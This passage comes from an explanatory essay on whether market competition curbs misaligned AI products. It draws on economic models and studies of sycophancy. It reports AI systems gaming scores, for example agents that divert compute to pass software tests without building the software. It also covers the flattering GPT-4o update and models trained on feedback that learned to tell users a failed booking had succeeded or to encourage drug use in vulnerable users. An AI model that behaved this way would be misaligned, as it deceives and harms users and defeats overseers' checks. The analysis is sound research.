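The effect on health is disputed. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and concluded that the evidence doesn't support this finding. Admissions were already falling when the cards arrived, as a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California faded. They also found the same "effect" when they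 applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the comparison with the rest of California but acknowledged that the decline wasn't statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

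Evidence from New York is more favorable. In the three years after the city introduced letter grades for restaurants, 35 percent more restaurants earned an A than in the three years before. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that researchers also linked the grades to fewer salmonella infections.

Several things made the Los Angeles cards possible. Inspectors had the legal power to enter kitchens and a list of specific faults, with 5 points off for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. Customers saw the grade before they ordered and could easily eat elsewhere, and the owner could respond by cleaning the kitchen. Compulsory display probably mattered too. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that after Maricopa County in Arizona made grades voluntary, only 58 percent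 of inspections led to a grade online.

An inspector could similarly grade a budgeting app by checking its totals. There is no agreed list of faults that covers what the flattering adviser leaves out, and any grade would be another proxy. Even the hygiene grades showed signs of this problem. Once the cards were in use, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

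## What do models of competing AI systems predict?

Unlike the used cars in Akerlof's example, an AI product may have aims of its own. Two recent mathematical models deal with this case. In one, a user consults several AIs whose aims each differ from hers. In the other, firms use AI agents that devote part of their computing capacity to raising a score, and that share changes with wages and prices.

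### A doctor with biased advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who asks several medical AIs what to prescribe. Each AI prefers better treatments but also prefers its sponsor's drugs. The researchers prove that if the AIs' biases roughly cancel out, the doctor can do about as well as she would with one AI that shared her aims.

Suppose two companies, North and South, each make a drug. For a certain patient, North's drug is worth 6 and South's is worth 8. Each company's AI scores the patient's health as the doctor does, but adds 4 if she prescribes that company's drug.

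| | Value of North's drug | Value of South's drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6 | 8 |
| North's AI | 10 | 8 |
| South's AI | 6 | 12 |
| Average of the two AIs | 8 | 10 |

The average is 2 points above the doctor's value for both drugs, so it ranks them in the same order she does. The biases cancel because each drug has only one maker and every maker has an AI in the market.

The general condition uses utilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 for how much someone values an outcome. Let *u* be the user's utility and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the utilities of the *k* AIs. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

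*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

differs from *u* by at most a small amount *ε*, whatever the user does and whatever the facts turn out to be. In the example, before rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1, both weights are ½, *c* is −2 and *ε* is zero.

This average determines whether some provider gains by telling the doctor the truth, though she never has to calculate it herself. Suppose neither AI mentions a side effect, and she prescribes North's drug. If South's AI told her about the side effect, she would switch. North's AI would lose 2 points and South's AI would gain 6, so South has a reason to disclose it.

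The same reasoning works in general. If the truth would help the doctor, it would also raise the weighted average of the AIs' utilities, because that average rises and falls with her utility. An average can't rise unless at least one AI gains, so some provider wants to tell her. By the theorem, the doctor is at most 2*ε* worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI in any Nash equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no provider could do better by changing only its own AI. If *ε* is 0.03, she loses at most 0.06.

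In this model, providers discipline each other even if the doctor never moves her spending from one to another. The researchers assume that providers care about what she prescribes, but not that they want to be chosen. The model therefore doesn't cover a company that mainly wants subscriptions to renew, unless renewals depend on good decisions.

### What the user has to know

The theorem makes strong assumptions about what the AIs and the doctor know. All the AIs see the same evidence, and any one of them can tell the doctor enough to identify her best choice. Each provider decides in advance how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a company does when it releases a finished model, and the doctor knows these rules before she asks anything.

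She needs to know how an AI's statements relate to the truth, though not who sponsors it. If an AI recommends North's drug to 70 percent of patients when the drug suits only 40 percent, she has to know this to discount the advice correctly. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn such things from an AI's past answers to them and to others. That is plausible for a drug that works within a week, but much less so for the flattering adviser, whose users may never find out which of its past answers were misleading.

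Another version of the model is closer to an ordinary market. The user tries every AI, works out how well each would serve her on average, and then uses only the best one. This version doesn't require the assumptions about the evidence or about how much an AI can convey. But the user still has to measure how well each AI serves her, which is close to the second of the six conditions, that customers notice harm and trace it to the product.

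### A bias that every provider shares

Suppose a man is deciding whether to quit his job and open a restaurant. Opening it is worth 6 to him and keeping the job is worth 8. He consults two AIs, and each adds 4 to the option he already wanted, which is the restaurant. Both AIs therefore value the restaurant at 10 and the job at 8, and any weighted average of their values gives the same numbers. Since the weights can't be negative, no choice of weights removes the bias.

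The best available constant, −2, is off by 2 points for each option, so under the theorem he could still end up 4 points worse off. Only 2 points are at stake, so the theorem guarantees him nothing.

If he will open the restaurant unless someone talks him out of it, silence from both AIs is an equilibrium, because an AI that spoke up would drop from 10 points to 8. Honesty can also be an equilibrium, because if both AIs tell him the truth, neither can hide it from him by going silent alone. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two will happen.

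Adding an AI with the opposite bias would help, such as one whose owner earns money when people keep their jobs, but adding a hundred more with the same bias would change nothing. Drug makers naturally have opposing interests. Many AI systems seem to share a bias toward flattery, though, and it is harder to see who would profit from an AI with the opposite bias.

### Experiments on whether biases cancel

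Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of AIs can come closer to a person's values than any single AI. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers created 100 imperfect copies by rephrasing the prompt, and these copies judged the same scenarios. In a second experiment, they compared AI judgments of movies with average human ratings. In a third, they compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers.

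Each time, the best weighted average was substantially closer to the human answers than the best single AI. In separate simulations, providers kept adjusting their AIs to suit their own aims, and the user did at least as well as the theory predicts, and sometimes much better.

The first two experiments tested the theory under favorable conditions. Their AIs differed only in the wording of their prompts, so many of their errors were probably close to random, and averaging removes random errors. The survey experiment is more convincing because it used real people and different language models. But none of the three experiments included AIs whose makers all gain from the same distortion.

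### Many users with different aims

Real providers serve many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to cover this. Each user picks one provider, and the providers may know different things. The researchers therefore compare each user's result with what a perfectly aligned AI could achieve using only the information all providers share.

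If providers can tailor their AIs to each user, every user does nearly as well as the benchmark in every equilibrium, provided a version of the original condition holds. Each provider's utility must split roughly into separate parts for separate users, and a weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user must come close to that user's own utility. The result still holds for existing users when new users with unusual preferences join.

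If each provider must offer everyone the same AI, the guarantee can fail completely. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn essentially nothing useful. Suppose a provider wants one customer to buy a fund and another to avoid it, but the same fact would lead both to buy. If its AI must give both the same answer, the provider may prefer that it withhold the fact. The guarantee holds again under a stricter condition, that some providers' aims are themselves combinations of their users' aims, and a few further assumptions.

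Combinations of language models matched the opinions of demographic groups in the survey data fairly well. Adding more models improved the match, but some groups remained harder to match than others. Errors were about 40 percent larger under the stricter condition.

This result is more favorable to personalized AI than one might expect, because earlier research found that a single provider can use private messages to exploit each user separately. In the model, competition prevents this exploitation only if the providers' biases toward a user cancel out. If all the providers flatter her, personalization may help each of them flatter her more effectively.

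### AI agents that divert computing capacity

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studied firms that can't choose between AIs. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper's views are Pinter's own and not necessarily the bank's.

Each firm in the model gives an AI agent some computing capacity, *A*. The agent divides it between the owner's work and raising a score that the owner doesn't value, for example by passing a software test without building the software. The amount it diverts to the score is *b*. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximize

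*m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. The agent's weight on the score is *ψ*, and *b*₀ controls how quickly diverting more capacity stops adding to the score. *X* is the total capacity that agents divert across all firms. As *X* rises, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely, for example if one agent disrupts software that many firms use. Owners can expect to keep a share *m* of profit after allowing for this risk.

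The agent diverts capacity until diverting a little more would cost as much in expected profit as it adds to the score. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, so further diversion costs the agent more in expected profit. Pinter calls this price discipline.

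It works only because the agent cares about profit as well as its score. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, no matter what happened to wages.

### How much wages restrain the agent

Suppose output is the square root of the product of labor and useful AI. There is one unit of labor, *A* is 1, and *b*₀ and *ψ* are both 0.1. If we ignore common losses for now, *m* is 1. If the agent diverts nothing, output is 1, and workers and owners each receive half, so the wage is 0.5.

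In the first case, the wage is fixed at 0.5 and the firm adjusts its hiring to the useful AI it has, so each unit of useful AI earns a profit of 0.5. Diversion adds to the score at a rate of 0.1/(0.1 + *b*), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 when *b* reaches 0.10, so the agent stops diverting there.

At that point, firms want only 0.9 units of labor, so a tenth of the workforce is idle. If the wage can fall, it does so until firms hire everyone. Useful AI then earns 0.5/√(1 − *b*) per extra unit, and the agent chooses *b* so that

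0.5/√(1 − *b*) = 0.1/(0.1 + *b*).

The solution is *b* ≈ 0.091. If there is a 40 percent chance of an event that destroys half of all output, *m* falls to 0.8. The left side of the equation then shrinks by a fifth, and *b* rises to about 0.133.

| Case | Capacity diverted | Wage | Output before any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, no common risk | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Flexible wage, no common risk | 0.091 | 0.477 | 0.954 |
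| Flexible wage, *m* = 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.466 | 0.931 |

In this example, the fall in wages reduces diversion by less than a tenth, while the common risk increases it by nearly half. Workers also pay for part of the discipline through lower wages, although they didn't choose the agent.

An agent with the wrong aim may still behave well. If *ψ* were 0.05 or less and there were no common risk, the agent would divert nothing, because even a tiny diversion would cost at least as much in profit as it was worth to the agent.

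In another of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more of people's work, reducing the share of tasks that need human labor from 65 to 55 percent. Wages fall by about 11 percent and restrain the agent less, but diversion still drops from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity because useful AI work becomes more valuable. This gain can disappear if firms respond by installing more AI.

### When expected losses lead to more diversion

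Common risk increases diversion because a loss reduces the firm's profit but not the agent's score. For example, an agent keeps its credit for passing a test even if the firm later loses the income from the software. If the loss reduced profit and score in the same proportion, the extra incentive to divert would disappear.

This can make expectations self-fulfilling. If agents expect others to divert little, they expect firms to keep most of their profits, so useful work is worth doing. If they expect others to divert a lot, profits look likely to vanish, and the score is the safer reward. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. The middle one is unstable because small errors in expectations would grow. The chance of a common loss is about 14 percent in the best equilibrium and 99 percent in the worst, although the firms,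 the agents and their aims are the same in both. The example assumes an extreme loss, which would destroy 99 percent of output.

Putting many firms' agents under one controller could reduce or increase diversion. A large controller takes into account how diversion affects all its clients. It has a reason to divert less because diversion raises their risk, but also a reason to divert more because diversion lowers the wages they pay.

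A loss can also temporarily reduce the risk of another. In a multi-period version of the model, a loss of 20 percent of income leaves people with less to invest in AI. Useful AI becomes scarcer, agents divert less, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 percent. The risk rises again as investment recovers, and this kind of correction requires a loss that the economy can survive.

To see which equilibrium is more realistic, Pinter asked four language models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) for values describing an imagined British economy of 10,000 software firms, and collected three assessments from each. The central values from these assessments imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent.

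This reassuring estimate rests on language models' guesses about systems much like themselves. Pinter also points out that the low diversion is largely an input to the economic model. The language models estimated how much capacity agents would divert without common risk, and the economic model added at most 0.13 percentage points to those figures. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. Firms could replace the guesses with data by measuring how much capacity their agents divert.

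### Too much AI or too little

When all firms buy more AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity. This diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. Each firm takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given when deciding how much capacity to buy, so firms tend to buy too much. In one of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

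With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work on software is then worth more, so agents in the software industry divert less. This reduction can outweigh any extra diversion in the device industry, in which case device makers were investing too little.

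In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in one industry and 0.25 percent in the other, and the second industry should expand. A small charge on AI capacity would make people better off if applied to the first industry and worse off if applied to the second. The case for expansion disappears if consumers can easily replace one product with the other, because the price of the scarcer product then rises less.

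### Paying for verification

Owners in the basic model can't control their agents, but Pinter also considers firms that pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for software that doesn't work. When all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful AI then becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. Firms spend slightly too much on verification if there is no common risk, but they may spend too much or too little if there is one, because verification also makes a loss less likely.

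The result is clearer if firms pay for the extra verification by buying less AI. If they all make a small shift of this kind from what they would choose for themselves, people are better off, provided the feedback from common risk isn't too strong. The firms have less AI but waste less of it, so useful output doesn't fall, and a common loss becomes less likely. No firm has a reason to make this shift alone, since the benefit comes entirely from the lower risk to everyone.

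## Can user feedback tell a helpful AI from one that only pleases?

Firms have to pay for verification, but they get customers' reactions almost for free. The market objection assumes that firms can tell from these reactions when their AI serves people badly.

### How companies collect and use feedback

Chatbot users give feedback by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, choosing between two answers side by side, and coming back the next day or not. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for this feedback.

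One use of user feedback is in training, where it helps set the score that developers adjust the model to raise. The score combines several measures, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each one counts. People can't rate millions of responses, so developers often train a second system, called a preference model, to predict which response people would choose. Its predictions then become part of the score.

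Companies also use feedback to decide which version to release. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they use the product.

User feedback measures are all proxies for helpfulness. A thumbs-up records how someone felt just after reading an answer, and only if they clicked. A side-by-side choice shows which answer a person liked better, but people who ask a question usually don't know the answer and may pick the one that sounds more confident. Usage and renewal figures cover longer periods, so they can reflect problems that come to light later, but people also return out of habit or dependence.

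Companies still have good reasons to use this feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that user feedback saves the cost of paid raters and helps a company adapt its AI to each user. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score, among other changes. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

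The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

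The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed complaints about the model's tone. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had given too much weight to immediate approval, which left users less satisfied over time.

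People who trust markets can fairly point out that OpenAI withdrew a faulty product within days, without a lawsuit or an order from a regulator. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if its A/B test results were good.

But the ratings had favored the update, and complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring led the company to withdraw it. In Hirschman's terms, the complaints were voice (objecting) rather than exit (leaving). OpenAI's account doesn't mention lost subscriptions, and users had hardly any time to cancel.

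The episode could also be evidence that users want flattery, since those in the trial liked the flattering version. The flattery was crude enough that people complained within a weekend, but a subtler version might have stayed in use.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. But these users weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and some may have just liked the way GPT-4o wrote. Their protests show that people can become attached to a model, but not that they want it to mislead them.

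### Do people prefer an AI that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

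The researchers then asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI. The AI endorsed one group's actions, about as readily as leading commercial models do, and disapproved of the other group's. Afterwards, participants answered questions on a seven-point scale.

People in the flattered group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the other group did and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

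In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts and read a reply. The pattern was the same, and the effects on judgment were larger. In one experiment, people who were told the reply came from an AI rated it lower than did people who thought a human had written it, but it influenced both groups equally. Participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair, so they may not have known they were choosing flattery.

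An A/B test would have led a company to release the flattering version, because people liked its answers better and intended to come back. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They left out a neutral version because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. An adviser that disagreed tactfully might have been more popular than either version.

The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, and someone who loses a friend months later because they never apologized might think less of the AI's advice. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the flattered participants may have been in the right.

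Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. Their results make this plausible, although nobody in the experiments paid for an AI or chose between rival products over time.

### Ratings before and after people discover the harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models as classifiers to look for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

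Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 cases.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false.

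This is probably because people who regretted a message knew something had gone wrong, while most of those with false beliefs did not. The method partly ensures this, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs of a harmful action. It is also unclear how the same users would have rated better answers, and people who seek reassurance may simply give higher ratings in general.

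Ratings can mislead even when users are honest, because users may rate an answer before they see its results. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI whether to send an angry message to a relative. If it advises them to wait, 600 click thumbs up. If it praises the message, 700 do, but 150 of them later regret sending it. If those 150 took back their ratings, the flattering answer would have 550 and lose. But most people never go back to an old conversation to change a rating, so the flattering answer wins by 700 to 600.

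Renewal figures might correct this mistake, but only if users blame the AI for the quarrel. A user who blames the relative will renew the subscription and may ask the AI for help with the next message.

### When AI systems learn from approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues warned about training AI on user feedback. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model from Meta to get more thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one test, the AI had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the AI admitted it, so the AI learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. A real traveler might not find out until reaching the airport, long after giving the AI a good rating.

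In another test, the AI discussed personal problems with simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings when it encouraged drug use or violence. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the AI learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behavior, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

This is a serious problem for market discipline, because nearly everyone has a good experience and says so, and even the people the product harms rate it well. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training helped little. Using a second AI to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation. The researchers made the users who were harmed easy to exploit, so the results show what such training can do, but not how often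 manipulation happens in real products.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied AI systems that compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another AI played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In the version discussed below, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of the messages.

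They then tested each trained model against its original version. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent, in percentage points. The last two columns show the share of messages that another AI flagged for misrepresenting a product in the sales task, or for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
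| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, although the article reported at least 78.

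The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media posts than for Llama's sales pitches. Qwen's flagged posts nearly tripled, and this result was stable when the researchers repeated the measurement. Llama's flagged sales pitches rose by only about 3 in 1,024, and two of the three measurements showed no increase. The paper's abstract puts a 6.3 percent sales gain next to a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods.

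The results also don't show that deception caused the gains. Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims, and Qwen misrepresented products more often with almost no gain in sales.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This closely matched the simulated gain, but the comparisons measured only how appealing the descriptions were. The participants never received the products, so they couldn't return a watch case that wasn't silicone or give it a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more than simulated ones and punish false claims.

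When the researchers described the audience with details such as age and income instead of biographies, training still increased misrepresentation in sales on average, but not disinformation in elections. The experiment is therefore most relevant to markets where people decide on a first impression and rarely learn whether it was right.

### Buyers who check the work

Defenders of markets can reply that professional buyers don't rely on first impressions. A company that buys a coding agent can run the code, measure how long repairs take and compare suppliers. Sharma and colleagues' data fit this argument. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1 percent of those had a moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But part of the gap must come from the subject, since code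 rarely involves moral judgments.

Professional testing of AI systems helps other people only if the AI's buyer shares their goals. Suppose a retailer compares two AI systems that write product descriptions and keeps the one that sells more. If a made-up detail, such as a silicone case, increases sales and few customers return the product, a careful test will favor the AI that made it up, even though it misleads shoppers.

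Developers have also begun to measure sycophancy directly. OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. This is a large drop, but OpenAI measured it with its own test, and a model can improve more on a test than in ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't determine why. The models may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

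They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgment, and the response the preference model scored highest was selected. The selected responses took over users' judgment about as much as responses picked at random. So developers can build a preference model that doesn't amplify people's taste for reassurance, but this one didn't correct for it.

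Feedback is most useful for faults that users discover before they give it, such as code that crashes or flattery heavy enough to annoy them. It tends to reward faults that feel good at first and that users discover late or never, as with the credence goods discussed earlier. A company that wants to remove those faults may have to release a version that its users rate lower, while its rivals are free to release the one that users like best.

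## Does competition expose hidden flaws or make them profitable?

Users often like flattery, so a rival may gain little by exposing it. But customers would mind a hidden charge if they knew about it. If a bank advertises a free account but earns its money from penalties in the small print, a rival could tell the bank's customers what they really pay and offer them a better deal.

Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition should work this way for equipment that needs costly supplies. A manufacturer could raise the price of the machine, cut the price of the supplies and tell buyers that the total is lower. Buyers would save money, and the manufacturer could keep part of the saving as profit. If buyers also assume that a firm hides its price because it is high, the cheapest firm has a reason to reveal its own, then the next cheapest, until only the most expensive firms still hide theirs.

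Yet firms do hide costs. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink cost about ten times as much as the machine over the printer's life. In a British survey, about half of respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services.

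### Why an honest rival may stay silent

In their 2006 explanation, the economists Gabaix and Laibson call a cost or flaw a shrouded attribute if a firm hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. In their model, unaware customers compare only the visible prices, while informed customers expect an extra charge and can avoid it with some effort.

Each firm sets one price for the basic product and another for an add-on, and decides whether to advertise the add-on price, which it can do for free. Customers then choose a firm, and informed customers decide whether to take steps to avoid the add-on. Everyone who hasn't taken those steps pays for it.

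In a variant of Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, a room costs $100 to supply. A parking space costs the hotel nothing, and the hotel can charge at most $20 for it. Half the guests don't think about parking when they book. The other half know about the charge and park elsewhere, which costs them $4 in time and trouble.

Half of the hotel's guests pay $20 for parking, an average of $10 per guest. Competing hotels use this $10 to cut their room prices, until a room costs $90 and no hotel makes a profit. A new rival considers charging $100 for the room and nothing for parking.

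| | Hotel that hides the charge | Honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised room price | $90 | $100 |
| Total cost to an unaware guest | $110 | $100 |
| Total cost to an informed guest | $94 | $100 |

Suppose the rival warns everyone about the parking charge. A guest who understands the warning books the hotel that hides the charge and parks elsewhere, because that totals $6 less than staying with the rival. A guest who misses the warning compares $90 with $100 and books the same hotel. The warning therefore helps the competitor's guests without attracting any to the rival. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing": teaching customers about a hidden cost makes them less profitable to every firm, so no firm wants to teach them.

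The general condition is simple. Let *α* be the share of unaware customers, *p̄* the highest possible price of the add-on and *e* the cost of avoiding it. Add-on income averages *αp̄* per customer, and competition turns it into a discount on the basic product. An informed customer receives the discount and spends *e*, so she prefers the firm that hides the charge if *αp̄* is greater than *e*, or

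*α* > *e*/*p̄*.

In the example, hiding the charge can last because *α* is 0.5, which is greater than *e*/*p̄* (4/20, or 0.2). If only one guest in ten were unaware, the discount would be $2. An informed guest would then pay a total of $102 at the hotel that hides the charge, and would choose the honest rival instead.

This is a problem for Hirschman's account, in which alert customers help everyone by leaving a bad firm. The informed guests here have no reason to leave, because the unaware guests pay for their discount. The hotel loses $10 on each informed guest but can't identify them when they book. Unaware guests overpay by $10 and informed guests save $6, so the average guest is $2 worse off because of the effort wasted on parking elsewhere.

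### How a worse product can survive

In the hotel example, competition returns the hidden income to customers as a discount. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets where the visible price can't fall far enough for that to happen. A credit card company, for instance, could pay people to open an account, but many would take the money and keep using another card, so companies avoid going much below a zero fee. This floor on the visible price means firms can keep hidden income as profit even when they compete fiercely.

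In this model, buyers can't avoid the hidden charge. Suppose a service costs $15 to supply, its visible price can't go below $10 and the hidden charge is $20. At that minimum, each customer pays $30 in all, and the firm earns $15. The service is worth only $20 to customers, so they wouldn't buy it if they knew the full price.

A firm that revealed everyone's charges could win the whole market at a total price of up to $20, earning $5 per customer. With two equal firms, each already earns $15 per customer on half the market, equivalent to $7.50 on every customer, so neither reveals the charges. With five, each earns the equivalent of only $3 on every customer, so revealing the charges is more profitable, and competition then pushes the total price down to $15.

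Now suppose the service is worth only $12 but costs $15 to supply. Customers who knew the full price would pay at most $12, so a firm that told them the truth would lose money on every sale. No firm will tell them, no matter how many compete, so deception is safest for products that are worth less than they cost to supply.

A better product can even help keep a worse one profitable. The five firms that sell the $20 service might also sell an equally useful one that costs $12 to supply and has no hidden charge. Competition keeps its price at $12, and informed customers buy it. Unaware customers see prices of $10 and $12, choose the $10 service and end up paying $30. If a firm revealed the charge, these customers would all switch to the $12 service, on which no firm makes a profit. Firms that would have revealed the charge if there were no better product therefore have no reason to do so.

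A better alternative is on sale throughout this example, so the third of the six conditions holds. But the informed customers have already switched to it, so they put no pressure on the firms that deceive everyone else.

Heidhues and colleagues apply the model to American mutual funds. Active funds pay managers to pick investments, while index funds cheaply copy a whole market. The number of active funds grew from 426 in 1975, just before cheap index funds appeared, to 7,223 in 2012. In one survey of 2,000 fund investors, fewer than one in five could give any estimate of their largest fund's expenses. Both facts fit the model, but the application assumes that most active funds are worse value than index funds, which some economists dispute.

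### What happened when StubHub showed full prices

In January 2014, the ticket resale site StubHub began including all fees in the prices shoppers first saw. According to *StubHub Remarks for the White House Convening on the Economic Case* (Dooley, 2023), the company expected to gain an advantage and force its rivals to follow. They didn't, and buyers thought StubHub's tickets were more expensive. Dooley, the company's head of government relations, said it lost significant market share and, in autumn 2015, went back to adding fees later in the purchase. Marketplace's *StubHub gets snubbed after publishing full prices* (2015) reported that some ticket brokers' business on the site had fallen by as much as half.

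StubHub tested the change on several million visitors in August 2015 before making it. Half continued to see full prices from the start, and the other half saw the fees, about 15 percent of the ticket price, only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) found in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that the second group spent about 21 percent more. They were 14 percent more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought chose more expensive tickets.

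Many of them did react when the fees appeared. On the last page, 19 percent bought, compared with 33 percent of those who had seen the full price all along. But hiding the fees had brought so many more people to that page that sales still rose.

Experience helped only a little. Hiding the fees still raised spending by 15 percent among people with at least ten earlier visits. The hidden fees didn't drive buyers away afterward, either. A year later, buyers in the hidden-fee group were about 3 percent less likely than other buyers to have left StubHub, although this figure leaves out people who gave up at checkout.

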